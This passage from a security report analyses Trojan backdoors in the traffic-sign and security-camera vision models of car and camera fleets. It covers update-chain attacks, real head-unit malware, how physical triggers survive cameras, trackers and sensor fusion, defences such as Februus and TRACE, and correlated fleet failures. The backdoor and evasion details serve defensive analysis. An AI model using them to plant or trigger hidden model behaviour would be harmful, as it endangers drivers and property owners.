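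The carmaker could program cars to stop using the sign model once its update information had been out of date for too long. This would limit how long a known Trojan stayed in use, but anyone who could block a car's connection could then switch off its sign recognition. How long to allow would depend on how well the car drives without sign recognition.

A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that do not work together. Classifiers are vulnerable to this because they depend on image preprocessing, the steps that resize, crop and rescale a camera image before it reaches the model. Suppose the old preprocessing delivers each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, and the new preprocessing delivers them in the order blue, green, red. If an attacker combined the new model with the old preprocessing, both files would still pass their hash checks, but the model would treat a red pixel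 of (200, 30, 30) as blue. It would also treat the red ring on a European speed limit sign as blue, the colour of the signs that tell drivers which way to go.

A similar mismatch can happen by accident, for example if a car loses power halfway through an update. Uptane's Director must account for conflicts between files, and each ECU signs a report of what it has installed, so an uncompromised Director can detect a bad combination. If the preprocessing runs on the same computer as the model, the carmaker can put both in one file with one hash. If it runs inside the camera unit, the carmaker has to record that the two versions depend on each other. The car could also run a few stored test images through the whole chain before using a new model.

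None of these three attacks lets the attacker choose the weights. They depend on faults or incompatibilities in the carmaker's own releases, so they would be most useful to an attacker who has already planted a Trojan by some other means.

### A Trojan with a valid signature

Uptane explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the systems that build and package the software. These exclusions cover most ways to plant a Trojan in a classifier. A sign model that acquired a Trojan through a contractor's labels or a supplier's network meets every condition for installation, because none of the conditions concerns how the model classifies a stop sign.

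Malware has already reached Android devices in signed updates. OffSeq's *Keenadu Firmware Backdoor Infects Android Tablets via Signed OTA Updates* summarises Kaspersky's finding that someone had inserted the Keenadu malware while the tablets' firmware was being built. Infections went back to August 2023. According to Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware*, Keenadu sits in a library that every Android app loads, which gives the attacker complete control of the device. An analyst can find Keenadu by reading the library's code, but a classifier Trojan delivered the same way would be harder to find because it consists of numbers among millions of others.

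Rollback protection can interfere with a repair. If the carmaker finds a Trojan in version 13 and wants to restore a clean version 12, its cars will reject the old release because its counter is too low. The carmaker has to release the old weights again as version 14, with new signed information. It should rehearse this procedure, because otherwise the engineers would be working it out while every car was running a Trojaned model.

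The Uptane Standard suggests combining Uptane with tools such as in-toto, which uses signed records to show who performed each step in producing a piece of software. For a classifier, such records could show that someone replaced the weights between training and release, but not that someone poisoned the training images before the first recorded step.

### The DoFun head units

In June 2026, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found an unusual Android app with no user interface. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car*, published in August, traces it to car head units, the dashboard computers that run navigation and music. The affected units use software from DoFun, a Chinese company that Help Net Security's *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware through built-in software* (2026) describes as an aftermarket supplier.

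The head units' own legitimate updater, TWCore, installed the malware. TWCore receives messages from the manufacturer's server that list app files to download and install. One setting in these messages lets it install apps that were not already on the unit. The driver didn't have to click on or approve anything. Antoniuk (2026), in *Hackers infecting Android car systems to build proxy botnet*, notes that earlier attacks on head units typically relied on physical access or software flaws.

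The first app, JarService, only unpacked a second program, which downloaded a third. The third program contacted the attackers' server every 90 minutes, sent details such as the unit's model and Wi-Fi network name, and received commands. It could open hidden web pages, which is useful for faking ad clicks, and could download and run more code. Kaspersky saw the attackers use only two of its nine commands. One fetched a module that routes strangers' internet traffic through the head unit, so that the traffic appears to come from the car. Kaspersky found links to two companies that sell such connections, and attributes the operation with high confidence to the MoYu Group, which has ties to BADBOX, a large network of infected Android devices.

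The malware modules that Kaspersky analysed were used for advertising fraud and the traffic business, and the malware did not alter a vision model. Kaspersky's *Botnet on the road* lists a slower infotainment system and internet connection as the likely effects on drivers. The attackers could run any code, so they could have done more on the head unit, but they would probably have needed a second break-in to reach a classifier on a separate driving computer.

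Nobody has published the number of infected units, and TechRadar's *Even connected car head units are being targeted by hackers now* describes the scale of the campaign as unclear. DoFun claims to serve more than 30 million vehicle owners, but that figure is its entire customer base. The addresses from which TWCore downloaded JarService contain dates from November 2024 to June 2026. If these are upload dates, the channel distributed malware for about 19 months before Kaspersky reported it.

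How the attackers got into the channel is also unknown. VicOne's *How BADBOX-Linked Malware Turned Automotive Head Units into Proxy Nodes* reports an analysis of TWCore by VicOne, an automotive security company, which found several weaknesses:

- Every unit contained the same login details for the message server.
- Messages travelled without encryption, and unsigned commands could reach the whole fleet.
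- TWCore did not verify the identity of the server from which it downloaded files.
- It checked each file only against a hash, using a method called MD5.

The hash did not protect against a false message, because an attacker who supplies the file can also supply its hash. A signature would have required a secret key that the attacker might not have had.

These weaknesses could plausibly have let an outsider forge an instruction, but the attackers could probably also store files on the manufacturer's systems. All three download addresses that Kaspersky lists are on the same internet domain as the updater's message server, whereas a forged instruction could have pointed to a file anywhere. The attackers could have gained this access through a break-in, a stolen account or someone with legitimate access, but Kaspersky does not say which.

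Uptane's double check would have stopped a forged message, and probably also a break-in at the server that sends the instructions, but not someone with the authority to sign new apps. DoFun told Kaspersky it had fixed the problem, although TechRadar describes the fix as covering most affected devices. Closing the channel would not by itself remove malware from units already infected.

Kaspersky calls this the first documented malware to reach head units by a route specific to them. VicOne notes that in 2025 the security company HUMAN had already reported aftermarket infotainment systems among more than a million devices in BADBOX 2.0, a later version of the network. The DoFun case is new because the malware came through the units' own updater.

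### From a contractor's wiki to the gearbox

Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* shows how a compromised server could affect driving. It describes a remote audit of an unnamed carmaker's telematics system, the equipment that connects cars to the company's servers. The researchers started with a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's wiki, which was open to the internet, and eventually gained control of the telematics system. An attacker with that control could have forced a gear change or turned off the engine while the car was moving.

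Highways News' *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control* lists weaknesses including poor password rules, no two-factor login and a badly configured firewall. The researchers also found commands for updating the cars' firmware. This was an authorised test of one company, so it does not show how common such weaknesses are. However, the testers used one system to reach the next, which suggests that the two probabilities in the earlier calculation might not be independent.

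Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* reports flaws that gave full access to an administration panel at Spireon, a vehicle-tracking company. From this one panel, an attacker could send commands to an estimated 15.5 million vehicles and update the firmware of their tracking devices. Neither Curry's findings nor Kaspersky's audit involved a classifier. An attacker who could already disable a car's starter or change its gears would need a Trojan mainly to disguise the attack.

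### Cars and cheap connected devices

The invented camera company has an easier task than the carmaker in some respects. Each of its cameras has one main chip and perhaps one software file, so there are fewer incompatible combinations. The company also controls all the software, so it doesn't have to coordinate dozens of suppliers. The Standard mentions IoT devices as a possible use for Uptane.

Cheap devices often check updates badly. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes a flaw in the firmware of Unitree's robots, including the Go2. Unitree encrypts its updates, but an attacker can obtain the key material, alter the firmware and produce an update that the robot accepts. As of 26 February 2026, the flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies it as a hard-coded cryptographic key in its own entry, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026).

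Hard-coding a secret key in a fleet of devices is a serious mistake because every customer receives a copy. If the camera company protected updates with one secret key stored in all 1,000,000 cameras, an attacker could buy a $30 camera, extract the key and forge updates that the other cameras would accept. If the company used public-key signatures instead, each camera would hold only the public key, which cannot create signatures, so extracting it would not help an attacker forge updates.

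The attacker would still have to deliver the altered file. According to the NVD entry, there was no publicly documented way to do this without the owner's knowledge when the flaw was disclosed. But a fake support message might persuade the owner to install the file, and the robot would not warn them.

Some devices are already infected when they are sold. Krebs on Security (2026) describes BADBOX 2.0 as software that comes preinstalled on many Android TV boxes. A separate criminal network, Kimwolf, has infected more than 2 million devices, most of them unofficial TV boxes. Its operators recently shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. One criminal group can therefore take over another's access to infected devices, so someone who wants a camera's images might later gain control of one that was first infected for advertising fraud.

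Cars are usually better protected, but the DoFun units show that one vehicle can contain both a carefully secured driving computer and a cheap Android device with its own internet connection. The Standard acknowledges that owners can replace the carmaker's ECUs with aftermarket ones. The risk to the sign model depends on whether the head unit can send messages to the driving computer and whether that computer checks them.

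### What the rules for vehicle updates require

UN Regulation 156 makes secure updates a condition for approving a vehicle type in countries that apply it. The EU has required it for all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles, does not apply it.

The regulation requires the carmaker to have a software update management system, with documented procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. The carmaker must be able to identify each software version in an approved system and verify its integrity. Before an update, it must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the new software is compatible with them, and work out which other systems the update affects. These duties reduce the risk of a model running with the wrong preprocessing. The carmaker must also assess whether the update affects safety or the vehicle's approval.

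The vehicle must also protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. For remote updates, it must have enough power to finish the installation, and it must return to the previous version or enter a safe state if the installation fails. It must inform the driver before and after the update, and it must not install an update while being driven if that would be unsafe.

A car is required to recover from a failed installation by returning to its old model, so an attacker who can make every installation fail can keep the old model in the car, with the same result as a freeze attack. The carmaker therefore needs to investigate repeated failures, even when each car has recovered correctly.

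ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers the engineering work behind such a system. It deals with the company's organisation, individual projects, the servers, the vehicles, the update packages and the campaigns that deliver them. Companies that follow it must plan, verify and document each of these, but can choose their own technical protections. Neither ISO 24089 nor Regulation 156 requires Uptane's two repositories, so a carmaker could use a different design and still comply.

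Retrained weights can change how a car behaves without any change to the program code, so a carmaker should treat each new set as a new software version, with its own hash and safety assessment. Both sets of rules are about vehicles, so they do not cover the camera company or, generally, a head unit that an owner buys and installs later.

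## From a trigger in view to a harmful action

Once a Trojaned model is running in a car or camera, the attacker still has to put the trigger in the right place, and the camera has to capture it clearly enough for the model to respond. In a car, the wrong classification must then pass through every stage between the classifier and the brakes without being corrected.

### What the camera does to a trigger

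A trigger's width in the image, in pixels, is roughly

s = f · S / Z

where S is its real width, Z its distance and f the focal length of the lens in pixels. Suppose that f is 2,000 and that someone sticks a 7.6 cm note on a 75 cm stop sign. From 40 metres away, the sign is about 38 pixels wide and the note less than 4. Dunnett and colleagues left triggers smaller than 4 pixels out of their experiments on detectors. At 10 metres, the sign is 150 pixels wide and the note 15. On part of the approach, the car may therefore be able to read the sign but not the trigger.

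*FIGhost*, a traffic-sign attack whose trigger appears under an ultraviolet lamp, also worked less well from far away. *FIGhost* (2025) argues that this doesn't reduce the threat, because the car acts only once it is close enough to recognise the sign. That holds if the car can detect the trigger from as far away as it can recognise the sign, which is doubtful for a small trigger.

Viewing angle narrows a flat trigger further. At 60 degrees from head-on, it appears half as wide. Poor light changes its colours and makes the camera use a longer exposure, which increases motion blur. For a sign at a sideways distance X from the car's path, the blur in pixels is about

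f · X · v · t / Z²

where v is the car's speed and t the exposure time. At 50 km/h, with X at 3 metres and an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the blur is half a pixel at 40 metres and about 8 pixels at 10 metres, more than half the width of the note. In this example, the note is too small at a distance and smeared close up, so the model sees it best somewhere in between.

Compression matters more for a camera that sends video to a server than for a car that analyses its own frames. Common formats divide a picture into small blocks and store colour and fine detail coarsely. A plain coloured patch that covers several blocks should survive compression, but a faint pattern may not.

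Attackers can prepare a Trojan for some of this variation. *DETOUR* (2026) used a mug as the trigger and trained the detector on views of it from several angles, at different sizes and in different parts of the image. It reports that the Trojan then worked at varying distances and viewing angles. *Phantom* uses interactions between real objects as triggers and reports success in physical settings. *CIS-BA* (2025) also uses real objects, and its trigger is a spatial relationship between them. In four videos with varied light, angle and distance, the attack succeeded almost every time on two YOLO detectors, and in two videos with more extreme angles and distances the success rate was only 5% lower. Six videos are a small test, but they show that a trigger can be an arrangement of objects rather than a small mark on a sign.

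### Digital triggers and real ones

Digital experiments can use triggers that nobody could put on a road. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) calls small white squares and noise spread across the image practically impossible to reproduce physically. This is convincing for noise but seems too strong for squares, given that BadNets used a Post-it note as a trigger.

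Dunnett and colleagues compared digital and physical triggers on traffic signs. They trained four detectors with a blue square as the trigger, then tested them on images with a digital square and on photographs of signs with a real one. The table gives success rates for two attacks. The first used poisoned data to make the detector report a false label. The second, their own stronger attack, changed the training procedure to make the detector miss the sign.

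| Detector | False label, digital | False label, real | Disappearance, digital | Disappearance, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 59.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 62.0% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 79.8% | 97.8% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 82.1% | 93.0% | 65.6% |

On average, using a real trigger instead of a digital one lowered the success rate from 95% to 84% for attacks that change a sign's label, and from 95% to 68% for attacks that make the detector miss the sign. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the trigger, since the two sets of images also show different signs and scenes. When Dunnett and colleagues used their stronger attack to change labels, FCOS still reported the true label for 44.4% of the photographed signs, compared with 6.8% of the signs with a digital trigger.

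The photographs come from *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), in which Doan, Nguyen and colleagues made a detector read real give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs. Their attack adds images of physical triggers to the training data. When Dunnett and colleagues tested it on four detectors, it did better on the photographs than on digital triggers with all four, for example 76.7% against 60.0% with FCOS. The attack had an advantage on the photographs because its inventors made that test set.

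*Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) used temperature as the trigger in an attack on thermal cameras, which detect heat instead of visible light. Digital and physical success were almost equal, with rates of up to 98.21% on digital test images and up to 98.38% at a real junction and car park. These are the best results, so they don't show how reliable the attack usually was. Together with the sign experiments, they suggest that a physical trigger can work well if the attacker trained for it, and that a digital success rate alone is a poor predictor of physical success.

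### Eight frames out of ten

A car doesn't usually act on a single frame. Its tracker links the detections in successive frames and decides whether they come from one real object. Suppose that the invented carmaker's tracker accepts a label when at least 8 of 10 frames agree. If the Trojan succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the tracker accepts the false label is

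P = 45 · p⁸ · (1 − p)² + 10 · p⁹ · (1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of exactly 8, 9 and 10 successes. When p is 90%, they are 19.4%, 38.7% and 34.9%, which add up to about 93%. When p is 60%, the total is only about 17%. On these assumptions, the tracker hardly affects the more reliable Trojan but stops most attempts by the less reliable one.

Consecutive frames from a real camera are correlated. At 20 frames per second, ten frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h moves 7 metres. The frames show the same sticker in the same light through the same dirty windscreen, so the Trojan tends to succeed or fail in all of them together. If it always did, the tracker would make no difference. The reliable Trojan's chance of success would be 90%, about three percentage points lower than with independent frames, and the mediocre one's would be 60%, which is much higher than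 with independent frames.

In a less extreme, more realistic case, the Trojan might succeed in 90% of frames on half of all passes, say those in good light, and in 30% of frames on the other half. The average is still 60%, but the tracker accepts the false label on about 47% of passes instead of 17%. Almost all of those passes are in good light, so an attacker who could choose the time of day would succeed even more often.

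*ShapeShifter* (2018), an evasion study, gives some evidence of how closely frames are related. It reports a drive past a printed, altered stop sign, recorded in 405 frames. The detector never recognised the altered sign as a stop sign, although it always recognised a real one beside it. If frames were independent, an attack that worked in 99% of them would produce such an unbroken run less than 2% of the time. Either the frames were strongly correlated or the attack was nearly perfect in that car park, and one drive isn't enough to tell which.

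The calculation also covers only one group of ten frames. A sign that stays in view for four seconds provides eight separate groups. At 60% success per frame, and again assuming independence, the chance that at least one group passes the test is about 77%. One passing group may be enough to cause a harmful action, depending on what the car does with the first label it accepts.

### Signs that production cars remember

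Some production cars keep that first label after the sign goes out of view. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

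The study tested altered inputs, not Trojans. The researchers put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from the cars' unmodified software. They designed the stickers on publicly available models because they had no access to the cars' own. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two, both on stop signs and with the same car, each worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring these attacks to unfamiliar models.

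The low figure is weak evidence of how often a Trojan would succeed. Most of the stickers probably failed because they exploited weaknesses of other models, whereas a Trojan is built into the model it is meant to fool.

The memory would affect both kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in each segment with probability h, then

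chance of hiding a real sign = h^m
chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − h)^m

An attack that hides a sign has to work in every segment, because the car stores a sign after one correct reading, but an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. With five segments and a success rate h of 60% in each, the chance of hiding a sign is about 8% and the chance of making a false one appear is about 99%. These figures assume that the segments are independent. If the attack succeeded or failed in all of them together, both chances would be 60%.

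When Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to attacks designed with full knowledge of the model, the average success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one hiding attack and from 87.1% to 45.1% for another. The false-sign version of the second attack had a success rate of 87.6%.

A Trojan that turns a stop sign into a speed-limit sign is meant to hide the stop sign and create a false speed limit. If the sticker is too small to detect from far away, the car may first recognise the stop sign and store it. A false speed limit could still appear when the car gets closer, leaving two signs stored at one location. The car's response would depend on its software, but the stop sign would no longer be hidden.

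Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the stickers failed on production cars. Their own results make that uncertain, because the one car without the memory resisted every attack and the only car they fooled had it. They tested at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure and judged success by what the car displayed, so the tests don't show how a car would have driven.

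### From a label to the brakes

A map may contradict the label. If the carmaker's map records a stop sign at a junction and the camera reports a speed limit, the car can follow the map and stop. But a car that always followed its map would ignore new signs and temporary limits at roadworks. If the fleet's cameras update the map, they may also add the false speed limit to it if the sticker stays in place.

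Lidar can check a sign's shape but not its text, so an octagonal shape should lower the car's confidence in a speed-limit label. Lidar can also detect a pedestrian or a parked lorry that the camera's model has missed.

The planner then determines how the label affects the car's driving. A false limit of 110 km/h has no effect in a traffic jam, and a planner could reject a jump from 50 to 110 km/h on a residential street. There is less reason for it to reject a lower limit, but that can be dangerous too if the car brakes suddenly on a motorway. A car that misses a stop sign may still brake for crossing traffic that it detects. In a driver-assistance system, the false label may only change a symbol on the dashboard.

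Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks that caused the detector to fail more than 70% of the time still had no effect on a full driving system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, say such attacks fail largely because attackers ignore the vehicle's physical properties, such as how quickly it can brake or steer and where its cameras sit. They began with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 highly relevant papers on attacks that affected the whole vehicle's behaviour, while much more research examines only the effect on the model's output.

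End-to-end software has no separate label for a tracker or map to check, but an attack on it must still last. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Crash* (2026) with an evasion attack, using a screen on a car ahead of the victim that changed its picture as the victim responded. They report diverting a simulated car to a false destination on 34 of 39 routes. They note that the victim keeps replanning, so it may return to its route if the influence lapses. A fixed roadside trigger that is visible for four seconds can't adapt to the victim's responses. It might cause one wrong turn or a brief swerve, but is unlikely to control a whole journey.

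### Whether a second sensor protects

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the lidar was compromised and the cameras were not. Hallyburton and Pajic put malware in the lidar's firmware with technical support from its manufacturer, Ouster. The malware was a Trojan in ordinary software rather than in a neural network. It stayed dormant until it received a coded light signal, then changed the sensor's measurements.

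They tested it on a tactical autonomous vehicle that ran its normal production software and combined lidar with cameras. From about 30 metres away, the signal set off one of three faults:

- The lidar stopped sending data, and the vehicle made an emergency stop.
- The lidar reported people who weren't there, and the vehicle swerved to avoid them and eventually abandoned its mission.
- The lidar removed a traffic barrel from its measurements, and the vehicle drove into it.

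The cameras were working normally and covered the same scenes but didn't prevent any of these results. Each result comes from a single demonstration. Hallyburton and Pajic didn't examine how the software combined the sensors, but the behaviour fits a system that relies heavily on lidar to locate nearby obstacles.

A vehicle like this might cope better with a Trojan in its camera model. If the model failed to detect the barrel, the lidar would still detect it, and the software would probably rely on the lidar. However, the lidar could not read the text on a sign. A second sensor protects the car only if it can measure what the first sensor gets wrong and the software lets its measurement override the first. The experiment also shows that a plausible false measurement can be worse than none, since the vehicle stopped safely when the lidar stopped sending data.

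### Cameras that only raise an alert

The invented security company's cameras don't control a planner or brakes, so a single failure to report an intruder may be enough to cause harm. The owner may not look at the recording until something is missing. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) uses an ordinary object, such as a T-shirt or hat, as a trigger that makes the detector stop drawing a box around a person near it. The study collected about 11,800 images and video frames of such scenes. Clothing suits this attack because it stays with the intruder, whereas a sticker on a wall works only while the camera can see it.

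Whether an intruder escapes notice depends on the alert rule as well as the trigger. Suppose an intruder is in view for 50 frames and the Trojan has a 98% chance of hiding them in each one. If a single detection raises an alert and the frames are independent, the intruder escapes notice 36% of the time. This rises to 98% if the camera saves power by analysing only one frame after its motion sensor responds. Requiring several detections in a row reduces false alarms from cats and shadows but also helps the intruder.

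A camera that counts lorries is much less sensitive to a single error. One hidden lorry hardly changes a day's total, so an attacker would have to hide many.

### Screening images while the model runs

A car or camera can also check images for triggers as they arrive. STRIP, which mixes an image with others and looks for unusually confident answers, can flag an image as suspect, but a car can't just discard its view of a junction. *Februus* was an early attempt to solve this by removing the trigger and then classifying what remains.

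Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, start from the fact that a trigger must strongly influence the model's answer. They use a method called GradCAM to compute a heat map

H = max(0, Σ αᵢ · aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the map of places at which the network found feature i, and αᵢ measures how strongly that feature supports the chosen answer. Februus covers the hottest region, and a second network fills the gap with what it expects to be there. The classifier then examines the repaired image. Without the repair, covering the region lowered accuracy by as much as 10%.

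Across four image datasets, Februus cut attack success rates from 100% to nearly zero with no loss of accuracy on clean images. It handled triggers covering up to a quarter of the picture. These were classification tests, and a speed-limit sign may be harder than most images because the number is the region that matters most on a clean sign. If the second network had to redraw a missing "3", it might produce an "8".

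Februus can cover a sticker on a stop sign, but a newer trigger may be the position of two ordinary objects, and covering those might delete a real road user from the image. *Phantom* reports that its attack also remained effective under existing defences.

Object detectors need their own checks because one image contains many objects. Dunnett and colleagues describe TRACE, a 2025 method that changes the background and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Confidence that barely changes may indicate a trigger. They didn't test their attack against TRACE, and they warn that defences designed for classifiers may not carry over to detectors. As of January 2026, they knew of no Trojan-removal method designed for detectors that worked across different types.

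Even an accurate check for triggers will sometimes flag a genuine sign, so the car needs a safe way to respond. If a car passes 200 signs a day and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, it will have two false alarms a day. The car could rely on the map, slow down gently or ask the driver. Braking hard each time would create a new danger and give attackers a reason to put up stickers that merely look like triggers.

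## How the threat changes from one model to an ecosystem

A Trojan test usually measures the attack success rate on one model. A carmaker can't tell from that rate how many of its 100,000 cars would make errors on the same day, whether the same fault has reached another company's devices, or how long a repair would take. The table compares a threat model for a single classifier with one for the two invented fleets and everything they depend on. Its last column gives the kind of evidence behind each difference.

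| Item | One model | Ecosystem | Basis for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Correct answers from one file | Correct answers on every device, and a service that keeps running | Outages of real fleets |
| Attacker | Someone who can corrupt the model and place a trigger | Also a supplier who never sees a car, or someone who only wants the fleet stopped | Argument |
| Entry points | Training data, weights and the camera's view | The same at every supplier, plus update servers, device reports and support staff | Mostly argument |
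| Time | One training run and one test | Years of updates, during which a fault can spread, fade or come back | Recalls, and argument |
| Success measure | Attack success rate and clean accuracy | Number of devices harmed, or days of lost service | Calculation |
| Recovery | Replace the file | Trace and repair every model, label and device that the fault has reached | Recalls, and argument |

The recalls and outages happened at robotaxi companies, and none of the reports attributes them to an attack. They are evidence of how vehicles in a fleet fail together and how operators react, but not of how often attackers plant Trojans.

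### Failures that come together

Suppose that each of the carmaker's 100,000 cars has a probability of 0.0001 of making a dangerous error in a given week. If the cars fail independently, the expected number of failures is 10, with a standard deviation of

√(100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 3

More than 20 cars would fail in only about one week in 600, so the carmaker could plan for 20 and nearly always cope. Now suppose that all the cars share one fault, which has the same probability of appearing in a given week. The mean is still 10, but the standard deviation is

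100,000 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) ≈ 1,000

In almost every week nothing happens, and about once in 10,000 weeks every car fails.

Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two cars, n the number of cars and p the probability of failure, the variance of the number of failures is

n · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1) · ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to about 100. Engineers comparing two cars would hardly notice a correlation that small.

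*Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (Shepardson, 2024) reports that in December 2023 a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Both cars ran the same software, which could mispredict how a towed vehicle would move. Two human drivers might also have hit the pickup, but they would have been less likely to do so for the same reason.

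A shared fault can recur long before anyone understands the first case. The second car arrived within minutes, but the company did not update its cars until the following month.

### How many cars a Trojan harms

The calculation above needs a correction for Trojans, because a car that carries one may never meet its trigger. The share of the fleet that an attack actually harms is

reach = c · m · s

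where c is the share of devices that carry the Trojaned model, m the share of those that meet the trigger, and s the share of encounters in which the whole device, including its tracker and planner, does what the attacker wants.

Suppose that every car carries the Trojan, so c is 1. The attacker puts a sticker on one stop sign for a day, 200 different fleet cars pass it, and the attack works on 60% of them. Then m is 0.2% and the reach is 0.12%, or 120 cars. To harm a tenth of the fleet in a day, the attacker would need stickers on about 83 such signs, assuming no car passes more than one. Physical work at the roadside limits the attack far more than the number of cars that installed the model.

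An attacker could raise m by choosing a trigger that is already common on the roads. But the carmaker's test cars would encounter that trigger too, and the carmaker would soon repair the Trojan as if it were an ordinary fault.

Recalls of real cars also show that many vehicles can carry a fault while few meet the condition that triggers it. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, regulators estimated that all 3,791 vehicles in one recall had a defect that could let a car drive on into standing water on a faster road. The recall followed an incident with a single unoccupied car. A later recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive into closed motorway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. If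 each involved a different car, about 0.3% of the fleet had shown the fault. Unlike with floods or roadworks, an attacker can choose when a Trojan's condition occurs, so its m may be zero for two years and then jump in a day.

Reach is a poor measure of what a burglar gains. A burglar who wears a trigger and visits five houses affects only 0.0005% of the security company's 1,000,000 cameras, but five houses may be all they wanted. The important number here is c, because it determines how many houses they could choose from.

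### One network behind two companies

The arrows below show the dependencies of the two invented fleets. A change to the item on an arrow's left can alter the item on its right.

```
public images → pretrained network → sign model → carmaker's update servers → 100,000 cars
                                   → camera model → camera company's servers → 1,000,000 cameras

labelling contractor → sign model
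cars' uploads and reports → labelling program → sign model
compression tool → camera model
```

A dishonest contractor can reach only the cars. Arrows lead from the pretrained network to all 1,100,000 devices, and the two companies may not know that they share a supplier. The cars appear at both ends of the graph because they help train the model they later install.

The graph gives the paths along which a fault could travel, without the probability that it would survive the journey. For ordinary errors, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested how much a shared component makes models fail together. Their subject was fairness. They wanted to know whether companies that use similar hiring software would all reject the same applicant. They compared the observed rate of joint failure with the rate that independent models would produce:

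H = (share of people whom every model fails) / (product of the models' separate failure rates)

If one model fails on 2% of cases and another on 5%, independent failures would coincide in 0.1% of cases. If they coincide in 0.5%, H is 5.

Shared training data reliably raised this ratio in their experiments. A shared pretrained network did not always raise it, which surprised them. The effect depended heavily on how developers adapted the network. For both images and text, failures coincided more when they kept the network fixed and trained only a simple final layer on its output than when they retrained the network itself. The partly surviving Trojan in BadNets' Swedish-sign model is consistent with this. The carmaker and the camera company could probably make their fleets less likely to fail together by retraining every layer. The evidence does not establish this, however, because Bommasani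 and colleagues measured ordinary errors, and an attacker can design a Trojan to survive retraining.

Models also depend on one another inside a single product. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to an unnamed company's deployed systems, which had millions of users. They found that weaknesses often lay in the code that combined several models' outputs. When one model let an invalid input through, the next had to process data outside the range it could handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix this. The evidence is first-hand, but it comes from one organisation, and the paper does not give counts.

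A company can trace which models descend from which only if somebody has recorded it. *CoEvolution* (Makris, Fournaris and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AI Model Bill of Materials", modelled on the component lists that accompany some ordinary software, and would attach to each model a security credential that its issuer can update or revoke. If someone found a Trojan in the pretrained network, both invented companies could then look up which of their models descend from it. The paper describes a project's plans and has no results for a real fleet. It also offers only an argument for its warning that poisoned data in one module may spread to others. Keeping these records still seems worth the small effort, since a company that doesn't know where its network came from can't act on a warning about the source.

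### When a model labels its successor's data

The carmaker's labelling program can copy a corrupted sign model's mistakes into the next training set if engineers built the program from that model or trained it on the same bad labels.

Let e be the share of wrong labels on one type of sign. Suppose that a model trained on those labels gets r · e of the next batch wrong, and that people correct a share k of its mistakes. After one round of retraining, the share of wrong labels is

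e_next = r · (1 − k) · e

Each round multiplies the error by r · (1 − k), where r is the growth factor before correction and k is the share of mistakes people correct. The error grows if this product is greater than 1 and dies out if it is smaller. With r at 1.5 and k at 20%, an initial error of 5% doubles to about 10% after four rounds. With the same r and k at 50%, it falls to 1.6% after four rounds. At this r, the error stays constant if people correct a third of the mistakes.

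No experiment has measured these values. For random mistakes, r may well be below 1, because a network trained on mostly correct labels can ignore some of the wrong ones. But a corrupted model makes the same mistake on the same kind of image every time, so its successor can learn the mistake more easily.

A Trojan with a rare trigger should gain little from the loop. Hardly any new images contain the trigger, so the labelling program has few chances to mislabel one. The cars may not upload even those few, since a confident wrong answer does not prompt their software to select them. A Trojan can persist more directly if engineers start each new model from the weights of the last one, which saves time but carries over whatever those weights contain.

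The loop is most dangerous when the labelling program also labels the test images. Suppose the sign model misreads 5% of one type of sign and the program makes the same mistakes on the same test images. The model would then score 100% on that sign. Adding more test images labelled by the same program would not reveal the errors. People should label at least the test images for important signs, without seeing the program's answer first.

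### Old and new versions on the road

A repaired model takes time to reach every car. In a fleet of 100,000, if 10% of the cars still running the old model install the new one each day, 48% of the fleet still has the old model after a week and 4%, or about 4,200 cars, after a month. By then, an attacker may have identified the old model's weakness by comparing the two versions.

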